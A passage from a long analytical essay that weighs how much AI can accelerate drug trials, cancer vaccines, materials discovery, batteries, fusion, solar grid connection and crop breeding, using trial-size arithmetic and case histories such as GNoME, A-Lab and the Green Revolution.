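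It is less clear whether approval of zasocitinib would count as a success for AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But the target was already known, and Nimbus's research president says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug is better evidence that computers can find an excellent molecule for a good target than that AI can find the target.

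Verge Genomics attempted that harder task for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. It applied machine learning to data from patients' tissue to choose a target, but its drug, VRG50635, never got beyond an early trial. The failure shows that starting from human data does not guarantee an effective drug, but it is weak evidence about AI in general because almost every other ALS drug has failed too.

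Recursion Pharmaceuticals photographs cells and uses machine learning to find compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. One compound, REC-994, was meant to treat clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans after a year suggested a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm it, and Recursion stopped the programme in May 2025. Another, REC-4881, did better in an inherited disease that causes many growths in the bowel. In December 2025 Recursion reported that the growths had shrunk by a median of 43% in 12 patients, in a trial without a placebo group. Other researchers had made both molecules, so AI's contribution was finding new uses for them.

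Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, has no results from human trials. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026 and was still preparing its drugs for human trials.

Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) contrast that sum with the handful of medicines that have got past phase 2. They quote a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, co-written by Scannell, that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". That is fair for the drugs tested so far, but most of them came from software several generations old. Rentosertib, for example, was designed before ChatGPT was released. At the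 usual pace, a molecule designed by an AI agent today would not finish phase 3 until the mid-2030s, so trial results will always reflect much older AI.

### The cancer vaccine

In August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that their vaccine against melanoma, a skin cancer, had succeeded in phase 3. The vaccine, intismeran autogene, treats people who already have cancer. After surgeons remove the tumour, each patient receives a vaccine made for that tumour alone, along with Keytruda, an existing drug that helps the immune system attack cancer.

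Machine learning is used for one step in designing the vaccine, choosing which protein fragments to target. A laboratory first reads the DNA of the tumour and of the patient's blood to find mutations that only the tumour has. Some of these produce altered protein fragments, called neoantigens, that the immune system might recognise. Algorithms rank the fragments and choose up to 34, and Moderna makes a strand of mRNA that the patient's cells use to produce them. *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI* (Holen, 2023) reports that Moderna also uses AI to schedule production, which matters because every patient needs a separate batch.

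To rank the fragments, an algorithm has to predict how well each one will stick to the patient's HLA molecules, which display protein fragments on the surface of cells. *Advances and Challenges in mRNA Cancer Vaccines* describes a widely used public program for this, NetMHCpan-4.0, which was trained on 85,217 laboratory measurements. The program is less accurate for people with rare HLA types, because fewer of the measurements come from them. Immune cells also may not respond to a fragment that sticks well.

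The trial randomly assigned 1,137 patients to receive Keytruda with either the vaccine or a placebo. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that after two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a relapse, compared with 70.0% of the placebo group. This means about one more patient in every eight avoided a relapse or death. It is too early to know whether vaccinated patients live longer.

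The result is slightly weaker than that of the earlier phase 2 trial, where the risk of relapse or death fell by 49% over five years, according to The ASCO Post's *INTerpath-001 Trial of mRNA-Based Individualized Neoantigen Therapy*. Moderna's shares fell 21%. Some analysts asked whether giving existing immune drugs before surgery might work about as well for less money.

The trial shows that the vaccine works, but not how much of the benefit comes from machine learning. DeepTech points out that no group received a vaccine with fragments chosen by another method. Choosing the fragments by hand would be hard, so some software is probably essential, but a simpler program might have done nearly as well.

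Better algorithms would not have shortened the programme much. The companies began working together in 2016, started phase 3 in 2023 and could launch the vaccine in 2027, according to Axios' *Moderna and Merck shares soar on mRNA cancer vaccine* (2026). Each vaccine takes about six weeks to make. Merck's Jane Healy told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Merck and Moderna's cancer vaccine is customized for each patient's tumor*, that she hopes to improve the algorithm by learning which mutations best predict a patient's response. The companies have to wait to see whose cancer returns before they can learn this.

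### Do trials take long because most drugs barely work?

Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they have to measure small benefits carefully. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge trials to show that it is worth taking. If AI produced drugs that worked very well, trials would be smaller and faster. In a later interview, he suggested they might take one year.

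The mathematics supports the claim about size. Suppose a share p₁ of patients relapse on the old treatment and a share p₂ on the new one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 10.5 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of a false positive. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving a drug's benefit roughly quadruples the required trial size.

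The next table assumes that 30% of patients on the old treatment relapse within two years, as in the melanoma trial. It also assumes that hospitals recruit 100 patients a month and follow each one for two years.

| Relapses on the new drug | Reduction in risk | People needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10% | 9,500 | 9.9 years |
| 24% | 20% | 2,300 | 3.9 years |
| 18% | 40% | 520 | 2.4 years |
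| 15% | 50% | 320 | 2.3 years |
| 3% | 90% | 70 | 2.1 years |

A trial of a treatment that cuts risk by 40% takes a quarter as long as a trial of one that cuts it by 10%. Beyond that, even a near-cure shortens the trial by only a few months, because every patient still has to be followed for two years. Researchers can stop early if the benefit is overwhelming, but only once it has appeared. In the melanoma trial, the two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still receiving their injections, so a six-month trial would have missed the vaccine's benefit.

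Teslo similarly distinguishes a drug's chance of success from the time needed to prove that it works. Osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, has an unusually good animal test, which uses rats whose ovaries have been removed. About 84% of phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Phase 3 trials for these drugs need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

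Trials of drugs to prevent fractures are so large because fractures are uncommon. If 1% of people break a bone in a year, a one-year trial needs about 12,500 people to show that a drug halves the risk. That is 40 times as many as for a disease in which 30% of patients relapse in a year. Even a drug that prevented 90% of fractures would need a trial of about 2,800 people. The same problem affects trials of any treatment that prevents disease in healthy people.

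Trial length also influences which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early signs of benefit for blood cancers, but do so about half the time for solid tumours. If AI supplied good drugs for every disease, companies would probably still test the ones with quick trials first.

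Ageing is the extreme case. Among people with a 10% chance of dying within five years, showing that a drug reduces this risk by a fifth would take a five-year trial with about 8,600 volunteers. Amodei suggests that AI-accelerated medicine could double the human lifespan to about 150, but nobody could observe that directly for many decades. He therefore hopes for biomarkers, measurements such as a blood test that would quickly show whether a drug slows ageing. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AI could help to find such markers, but the data to confirm them would have to come from human trials at their present speed.

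Trials also have to be large enough to detect rare harms, however well the drug works. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. Some harms also take years to appear.

Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for diseases where treatments show an effect within weeks, such as infections and psoriasis. It is much weaker for preventing heart disease, dementia or ageing, which cause much of the ill health in rich countries.

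### The Covid-19 vaccines

The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 show how fast development can go under the best conditions. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received it on March 16. Phase 3 trials began in late July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on December 18, about eleven months after the design, which is nearly 15 times as fast as the standard path.

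Design took less than 1% of those eleven months, so using AI to design the vaccine faster could hardly have shortened them. AI might have helped in the decades before, when researchers were learning how to deliver mRNA and stabilise the virus's spike protein.

The trials were quick partly because the vaccines worked so well. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill, compared with eight in the vaccine group. By the formula above, about 2,700 volunteers would have been enough to show that such a vaccine works. The trial had more than 43,000, which made the estimate more precise and gave researchers a better chance of noticing side effects.

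Other conditions that sped up the Covid-19 vaccines are harder to repeat. The virus was spreading so fast that within months enough trial participants had caught it to show whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped trial phases usually run in sequence, and governments paid for factories before the trial results were known. Regulators also reviewed the data as it came in.

Amodei thinks approval of the COVID vaccines should have taken about two months instead of nine, apparently counting from the first human injection. That would have been very difficult with an ordinary trial. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and counted infections from two weeks after the second, so a two-month schedule would have left less than three weeks to compare the groups. Researchers could have gone faster by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but such trials raise serious ethical questions,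 and researchers learn little from them about how well a vaccine protects older people.

Even the large trials of mRNA vaccines missed a rare side effect. In spring 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors noticed heart inflammation, mostly in young men. It affected about one in 10,000 males in their late teens. The vaccines' benefits still far outweighed this risk for most people, so early authorisation was the right decision. But it worked because health agencies kept looking for harms afterwards.

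### Changes to the rules

Regulators have recently tried to remove delays that have nothing to do with biology. In June 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, aiming to review them in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Saving ten months would shorten a drug's standard 13.5-year path by about 6%.

In February 2026 FDA leaders said that one main phase 3 trial, backed by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the two the agency had traditionally asked for. Generate Biomedicines, for example, is running two trials of an AI-optimised asthma antibody, each with 786 people, and expects recruitment to last from January 2026 until the first half of 2028. If the same hospitals had to fill only one trial, they might finish recruiting about a year sooner. But one trial is more likely than two to give a misleadingly good result.

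The largest savings would come from measuring outcomes that appear sooner. In December 2025, after a 12-year effort by researchers, the FDA accepted bone density as a measure of whether an osteoporosis drug works. Companies can now measure density after about two years instead of waiting for thousands of people to break bones. Teslo blames most of the 12 years on scattered data, weak funding and an unclear approval process. AI could help analyze the data, but companies would still have to agree to share it.

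Other countries have focused on getting trials started. China decided in September 2025 to review applications for some trials within 30 working days instead of 60. Since April 2026, Britain has let some lower-risk trials begin after little more than a notification. Australia has long used a similar system for most early trials, and industry leaders told Teslo that treatment there starts about twice as fast as in the United States. Teslo considers this especially useful for AI because small early trials supply the human data that models lack. Amodei has asked regulators to prepare for many drugs that work very well and not to be too sceptical of them.

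Combining these changes would help much more than faster discovery alone. Suppose AI eliminated the 4.5 years of discovery, regulators reviewed each drug in three months, and faster recruitment and better measures cut the three trial phases from 6.5 years to four. Including a year of animal tests, a drug would take 5.25 years instead of 13.5, making development 2.6 times as fast. The number of new drugs a year could rise much further if fewer failed and someone paid to test more of them at once. A tenfold speed-up for a single drug would require nearly everything to go as well as it did for the Covid-19 vaccines.

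### Cures that do not reach patients

Antibiotics that have existed for about half a century can cure tuberculosis. The usual six-month course succeeds in nearly 90% of patients, but the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the disease killed 1.23 million people in 2024, more than any other single infection. About 10.7 million people fell ill that year, but health services diagnosed and reported only 8.3 million. Most of the other 2.4 million or so had no chance of proper treatment.

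Malaria drugs usually work within three days and cost a few dollars at most. The WHO estimates there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with about 95% of the deaths in Africa. Most of those who died were young children. Some lived too far from a clinic or arrived too late. New medicines are also needed because the parasite is becoming resistant to the main drug in several countries.

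Amodei is right that doctors and patients generally adopt a good drug once they can get it. These deaths occur among people who cannot get the drugs they need or have not been diagnosed. AI can help with diagnosis. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is useful where radiologists are scarce. A clinic using it still needs an X-ray machine, a laboratory test to confirm the result and a reliable supply of antibiotics for six months.

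## Energy and materials, from AI predictions to working plants

A new battery material needs no clinical trial, but like a new drug it often takes more than a decade to reach customers. Somebody has to make it, show that it lasts, learn to produce it by the tonne and build a factory. So far, AI has mainly sped up the earlier step of proposing compounds worth making. Predictions of new materials now outpace laboratory synthesis by orders of magnitude, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026).

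### How AI searches for materials

Most searches look for crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. To predict whether a proposed crystal can exist, researchers compare it with every mixture of other compounds that contains the same atoms in the same proportions. If E is the crystal's energy per atom and E_mix is the energy of the lowest such mixture, then

stability margin = E_mix − E.

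A crystal with a positive margin has no lower-energy mixture to turn into, so researchers call it stable. They usually calculate these energies with density functional theory, an approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. The calculation can take hours for one crystal. Machine-learning models trained on earlier calculations estimate the energies in a fraction of a second.

With a generative model, a researcher specifies a property and the model proposes crystals that should have it. Microsoft tested its model MatterGen by requesting materials with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. Its partners made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, which is fairly close. However, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that chemists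 had already made that compound in 1971.

The calculations are also less precise than a list of "stable" compounds suggests. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error at tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, about as large as most compounds' stability margins. If a calculation gives a margin of 20 meV per atom and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 meV per atom, the chance that the compound is unstable is about 31%. Searching through millions of candidates makes this worse, because it picks out many that look stable only through error.

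### GNoME and A-Lab

On November 29, 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had produced 2.2 million crystal structures. GNoME predicted that 380,000 of them were stable, and these went into the Materials Project, a public database, as Berkeley Lab (2023) reported. DeepMind called the collection "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". On the same day, a Berkeley team described A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, bake them and identify the products from how they scatter X-rays. In 17 days, A-Lab had apparently made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

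Both results soon drew criticism. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a random sample of the 380,000 structures. According to 404 Media, they found none that was at once credible, useful and novel, and they wanted to reserve the word "material" for compounds with some demonstrated use. They still expected the full list to include some strikingly new compounds. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in its paper.

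Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably disordered versions of the predicted crystals, many of which chemists already knew. In the predicted crystals, each element has its own positions, but in the disordered versions two elements are randomly distributed over the same positions. Telling the two forms apart from powder X-ray data often takes careful analysis.

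The Berkeley team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They checked 40 of the reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that was in the software's training data and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

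A-Lab showed that robots can make dozens of predicted compounds in under three weeks, if disordered versions count. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's stable candidates, but a hundred laboratories would need only about three. By 2026 A-Lab was running experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. Making compounds therefore need not remain a bottleneck. Finding one that is better than what factories already use is much harder. Counting crystals does not measure progress on that problem, so DeepMind's figure of 800 years should not be read as 800 years of progress.

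### What laboratories have made since

The most careful recent test also produced some of the least favorable results. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted together the ingredients for 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable, then examined what formed. Six had the predicted structure, but two of those were already known and one closely resembled a known compound, which leaves three clear discoveries. Another ten were disordered, and 11 separated into several different compounds.

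Other groups' results vary widely. Gautier and colleagues attempted 16 predicted compounds from a single chemical family and made 15, all with compositions nobody had reported. Narayan and colleagues attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), seven of 16 targets formed, but six of those were already known, even though they were listed in the database as purely theoretical. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that Gautier's team did so well because chemists have good intuition about the family it chose.

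Better software could supply some of that intuition. A model that uses only a compound's formula had estimated the chance of disorder for each of the 34 targets. The estimate was about 20% or less for all six that formed as predicted, and above 50% for 14 of the failures. Skipping those 14 would have raised the success rate from 18% to 30%. The sample is small, but a filter like this takes very little computing power.

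Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough, show that a new compound can be far from useful. An AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of computing on one graphics processor and flagged 68,000 possible superconductors, according to 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) reports that researchers made four of them and confirmed that all four superconduct. These four would not improve any magnet, because the best works only below 6.5 kelvin. Niobium-titanium, long used in hospital scanners, works up to about 10 kelvin, and the best superconductor known at normal pressure works up to about 133 kelvin.

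A search for electrolytes, the liquids that carry ions between a battery's electrodes, came closer to a useful product. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes how Ma, Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu had software choose about ten electrolytes at a time, tested them in real batteries and fed the results back. After seven rounds and about 70 experiments, they had four new solvents that rivalled the best existing electrolytes in repeated charging. The software learned from measurements of the performance the researchers wanted rather than from a calculated energy.

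General AI agents can now plan such work. Pires and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a database of about 15 million calculations and asked for a cheap, non-toxic solar material that nobody had tried in a cell. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, the agent rejected its first choice because the ingredients would probably form a disordered alloy, and settled on a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. A later calculation agreed closely with its estimate of how the compound absorbs light. But chemists have made the compound only once, in 2011, with half of the zinc atoms missing, and nobody has built a solar cell with it. Pires and colleagues note that checking a synthesis requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

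AI models are still weak at working out how to make a compound. In a mid-2026 test, Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers need for stacking chips. All seven found candidates that passed the computer checks, but between them they found only one candidate with a plausible way to make it. Newer models may do better.

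### Companies that build laboratories

Investors have responded by paying for laboratories as well as software. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped create GNoME. Fedus gives his reasons for building a laboratory in an interview described in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Published papers leave out crucial details of how researchers made a material, and two groups can get different results from the same experiment. Almost nobody publishes failures, so an AI trained on papers learns mostly from experiments that worked.

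Fedus also reports that soon after Periodic set up a small laboratory, its scientists were producing more data than they could understand and asked for help. This supports the optimists because, if it is typical, a shortage of thinking limits even physical research once robots do the routine work. Periodic's first model, released in September 2026, interprets X-ray patterns, the task that caused the trouble at A-Lab. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company has also worked with a chip maker whose chips overheat.

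Other companies are following. CuspAI, a British company, raised $450 million in July 2026 and signed up Nvidia, Meta and more than 45 other partners (Dina, 2026, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*). On December 1, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that will use Lila Sciences' AI and robotic laboratories to test coolants, fuels and packaging, Newsroom America reports. Google DeepMind announced plans in December 2025 for an automated materials laboratory in Britain. Microsoft said in May 2025 that its AI agents had found a new coolant for data centres in about 200 hours and chemists had made it within four months. That is fast, but a prototype coolant still has to run for years without corroding the computers it cools.

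### Twenty-eight years of lithium iron phosphate

Lithium iron phosphate, a cheap material that has recently helped lower battery prices, illustrates what takes up those years. It forms the cathode, the electrode that takes in lithium as the battery discharges.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1996–97 | John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reports that the compound works as a cathode, but it conducts electricity badly |
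| 1999 | Researchers in Canada solve much of the problem by coating the particles with carbon |
| 2006 | Power tools with cells from the American company A123 go on sale |
| 2008 | The Chinese company BYD sells a plug-in hybrid car that uses the material |
| 2020 | BYD and Tesla put it in popular electric cars |
| 2024 | Nearly half of the world's electric-car batteries, by capacity, use it |

If AI had supplied the carbon-coated compound in 1996 and everything else had taken as long, the 28 years would have shrunk to about 25. Most of those years came after 2006. The material stores less energy per kilogram than nickel-based alternatives, so carmakers mostly avoided it, and Chinese subsidies from 2017 rewarded cars with a longer range. Engineers then found ways to pack cells more tightly, the subsidies shrank and factories grew. Some of that time went to engineering that AI could speed up,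 but much of it went to waiting for people to want electric cars. The next cathode may spread faster because the cars and factories already exist.

Proving that a product will last also takes time. A carmaker typically guarantees a battery for eight years, and a solar manufacturer guarantees its panels for 25 or more. Engineers shorten the wait by testing at high temperatures. As a rough rule, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, so a test 40°C hotter than normal use runs 16 times as fast and simulates 25 years in about 19 months. This works only if heat causes the same failures as ordinary use.

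Perovskites, crystals that absorb light strongly, often break that rule. Their efficiency in solar cells rose from 3.8% in 2009 to more than 26% in the laboratory by 2024, far faster than silicon's did. The British company Oxford PV shipped its first commercial panels, which combine perovskite with silicon, in 2024. But light, heat, moisture and voltage can combine to damage perovskites in ways that testing each one separately misses. A standard certification test keeps panels at 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Passing it rules out some early failures but doesn't prove that a panel will last for decades.

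Machine learning has already shortened some battery durability tests. In 2019 Kristen Severson and colleagues used data from the first 100 charges of lithium iron phosphate cells to predict how many charges each would survive, with an error of about 9%. Some of the cells lasted more than 2,000. The following year, Peter Attia and colleagues used such predictions to compare 224 ways of charging a battery quickly, and found good ones in 16 days instead of more than 500. But the method needs data from cells that have already aged, so it helps less with a new kind of battery than with variations on a known one.

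Making larger quantities of a material brings further problems. Rainbow, a system of four robots, carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals and then scaled up production 30-fold, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Going from grams to tonnes means scaling up a million-fold. Powders mix and heat unevenly in large vessels, and impurities that hardly matter in a flask can ruin a whole batch.

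### Fusion

Fusion power would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. Most designs heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees, making it a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, magnets hold the plasma away from the walls.

AI is well suited to controlling the magnets, because the plasma can become unstable within milliseconds. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program in simulation and then used it to control a real tokamak in Lausanne. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a team led from Princeton reported a program that could predict one common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Specialized chips may also help. Brookhaven National Laboratory's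 *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) describes new ones for monitoring and controlling plasma. Fast simulators also let engineers try thousands of operating plans before a machine is built. DeepMind and the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems have been doing this for Commonwealth's tokamak, SPARC, since 2025.

No fusion machine supplies electricity to a grid. The National Ignition Facility in California has got more energy out of its fuel than its lasers put in. In one April 2025 shot, it got 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1, but the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The next large machines are still under construction, and the table gives their builders' schedules as of early 2026.

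| Machine | Place | Next goal |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Massachusetts | First plasma in 2027 |
| BEST | Hefei, China | Completion in 2027 |
| Orion | Washington state | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 |
| ITER | France | First experiments in 2034, deuterium and tritium in 2039 |

ITER, a project of more than 30 countries, once planned its first plasma for 2016, but the date has slipped by 18 years. Large steel sections arrived with mismatched edges, cooling pipes cracked from corrosion, and the pandemic stopped work. Little of the delay came from ignorance of plasma physics. SPARC is moving much faster, partly because stronger magnets allow a smaller machine. Even so, construction began in 2021, the year Commonwealth first demonstrated such a magnet, and the first plasma will come six years later if the schedule holds.

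Cost is also a problem for the magnets. Their superconducting tape costs about $300 per kiloampere-metre, the amount needed to carry 1,000 amperes over one metre. For a compact fusion plant to be economical, that price has to fall to about $10, according to a US government project page cited in *Generating is not discovering* (2026). If the tape followed Wright's law, with the typical 20% fall in price for each doubling of cumulative production, that thirtyfold drop would take about 15 doublings, or nearly 40,000 times as much cumulative production. Finding a cheaper way to make the tape, or a better superconductor, would avoid most of that increase. This is one of the areas where AI could help fusion most, and a reason to take materials companies' interest in superconductors seriously.

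Some of fusion's remaining problems are gaps in knowledge, but closing them also requires construction. Nobody knows how long reactor walls will survive bombardment by fast neutrons, or whether a plant can produce enough tritium to replace what it burns. Simulations can narrow the choice of designs, but to test them, engineers must first build an intense source of fast neutrons.

### Solar farms and batteries that wait for the grid

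Engineers have already solved the problems of invention for solar power, but not for fusion. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of a large solar plant in 2024 at $691 per kilowatt. Panels cost 10 cents a watt, or $100 per kilowatt, so free panels would make the plant only about 14% cheaper. The rest of the money pays for frames, wiring, electronics, land, labour, permits and grid connection. Installation and grid connection have also become a large part of the cost of large batteries. The energy research group Ember estimated in October 2025 that a storage project outside China and the United States cost $125 per kilowatt-hour, of which $50 went on installation and grid connection.

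Rooftop solar shows how much of this cost is avoidable. American households pay around $3 a watt, while Australian households pay around $1 before subsidies for similar panels. Australian installers spend less on finding customers and generally do not wait weeks for a permit. Closing most of that gap requires no new technology, but software does help. In American towns that use SolarAPP+, a free program that checks permit applications automatically, typical projects in 2023 finished permitting and inspection about three working weeks sooner than others. The program applies fixed rules, so towns could have had most of this gain without modern AI.

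For large projects in the United States, the wait for a grid connection matters more. Berkeley Lab's annual survey found that the typical time from connection request to completion was nearly five years for plants completed in 2023, up from less than two years for those completed in 2008. The grid operator has to study how each new plant would affect the network and which lines or transformers need upgrading. Most applicants drop out, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for the others.

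Software can shorten these studies. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, tested a program that took 10 days to complete a study that had taken nearly two years by the usual method, with largely similar results. If studies took two of the five years and became instant, a plant would connect after three years, or 1.7 times as fast. This gain could shrink if AI also made applications easier to prepare and developers filed ten times as many speculative requests, because the operator would have more of them to sort through.

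After the studies, somebody has to build the upgrades. A large transformer can take two to three years to arrive, because few factories make them and data centres need them too. New transmission lines take longer still. Developers proposed SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006, but permits, lawsuits and changes of route delayed construction until 2023. They planned to finish in 2026. AI could draft the environmental reports or suggest a route that would draw fewer objections, but it could not make a landowner or a court agree.

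Robots can already do part of the construction. In 2024 the American power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts heavy solar panels into place, and said it could halve the time and cost of installing them. Labour accounts for about a tenth of the cost of a large American solar plant, so halving all labour costs would lower the total by about 5%. Robots would help more where workers are scarce or the heat is dangerous.

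China has shown how fast people can build when permits and connections are ready. In May 2025, as developers rushed to beat a change in electricity pricing, it connected about 93 gigawatts of solar power, compared with about 50 gigawatts installed in the United States in all of 2024. China did this mostly with ordinary crews and existing panels. Countries therefore already differ tenfold in how fast they build solar power, and most of that difference has little to do with AI.

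## Hunger and the history of crop improvement

Synthetic fertiliser and the high-yielding crops of the 1960s and 1970s were technological changes as large as the ones optimists expect from AI, and they now help to feed billions of people. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes that AI will bring a "second Green Revolution", with better crops and more efficient supply chains, and help poor countries catch up with rich ones. The first Green Revolution raised harvests very quickly in a few places but took decades to spread.

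### Fertiliser and short-stemmed crops

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but most cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, the starting material for fertiliser. Carl Bosch and the chemical company BASF had a factory running by 1913, but farmers in poor countries used little synthetic fertiliser until the 1960s. World use has grown about tenfold since then. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic fertiliser fed nearly half of humanity.

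Traditional wheat and rice could not make full use of so much nitrogen, because their heads of grain grew heavy and their tall stems fell over. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, crossed local wheat with a short-stemmed Japanese type and released the first resulting varieties in 1962. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines released a short-stemmed rice, IR8, in 1966. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, or more than 10% a year. New seed, fertiliser, irrigation and extra land all contributed.

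Few places matched that pace for long. Evenson and Gollin give the best-known estimate of the overall effect in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*. According to Barry and colleagues, they estimated that yields in developing countries would have been 20 to 24% lower without the Green Revolution, which means the Green Revolution raised yields by 25 to 32%. In *Two blades of grass*, Gollin, Worm Hansen and Wingender compare places that benefited from the new varieties at different times and to different degrees, and find that the varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010.

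A 44% rise over 45 years averages only 0.8% a year. Yet Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay would have left income per person in developing countries 17% lower in 2010. A technology that meets a basic need can change hundreds of millions of lives even if it improves far more slowly than computer chips.

### Why yields rise slowly

American corn is one of the best-measured crops. Barry and colleagues found that yields of hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing two inbred lines, rose 1.2 to 2.4% a year over three decades. At those rates, yields double every 29 to 58 years. Average American corn yields grew at a similar rate over a longer period, rising more than fivefold between 1940 and 2015, or about 2.1% a year. Fertiliser, pesticides and machinery contributed to that growth, as well as better seed.

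Breeding is slow because plants take time to grow. A wheat breeder crosses two parents, then usually grows about five more generations until each line breeds true. Several years of field trials follow, and then seed companies multiply the seed. The process commonly takes about ten years.

The trials take years because soil and weather affect yield much more than a new variety does. In Illinois field tests that Barry and colleagues reproduce, the same hybrid yielded 180 bushels an acre at one site and 119 at another. In three patents they list, the new hybrid beat the ones grown alongside it by an average of only 0.7 to 2.6%. If yields on neighbouring plots vary by about 10% for reasons unrelated to the seed, a breeder needs about 400 plots of each variety for an 80% chance of detecting that one is 2% better. The trials also have to run for several years, since a variety that does best in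 a wet summer may do badly in a dry one.

Photosynthesis limits how far yields can rise. About half of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that leaves cannot use, and plants lose much of the rest as heat and in their own chemical reactions. Xin-Guang Zhu and colleagues calculated in 2008 that corn and similar plants can turn at most about 6% of the sun's energy into plant matter. A field in the American Midwest receives roughly 2,400 megajoules of sunlight per square metre in a 120-day season. At 6% efficiency, with half of the plant's weight in grain, it would yield about 800 bushels an acre.

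A century of progress at 1.5% a year would multiply today's average of about 180 bushels by 4.5, to about 800, which is also the theoretical maximum. Making that progress in a decade would therefore require the average field to reach the maximum within ten years. Even the maximum overstates what is possible, because young plants leave much of the ground bare for the first few weeks. The record is about 624 bushels, set by a Virginia farmer in 2023.

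### What DNA prediction, gene editing and AI can change

Breeders have a standard equation for how fast they can improve a crop:

gain per year = i × r × D ÷ L.

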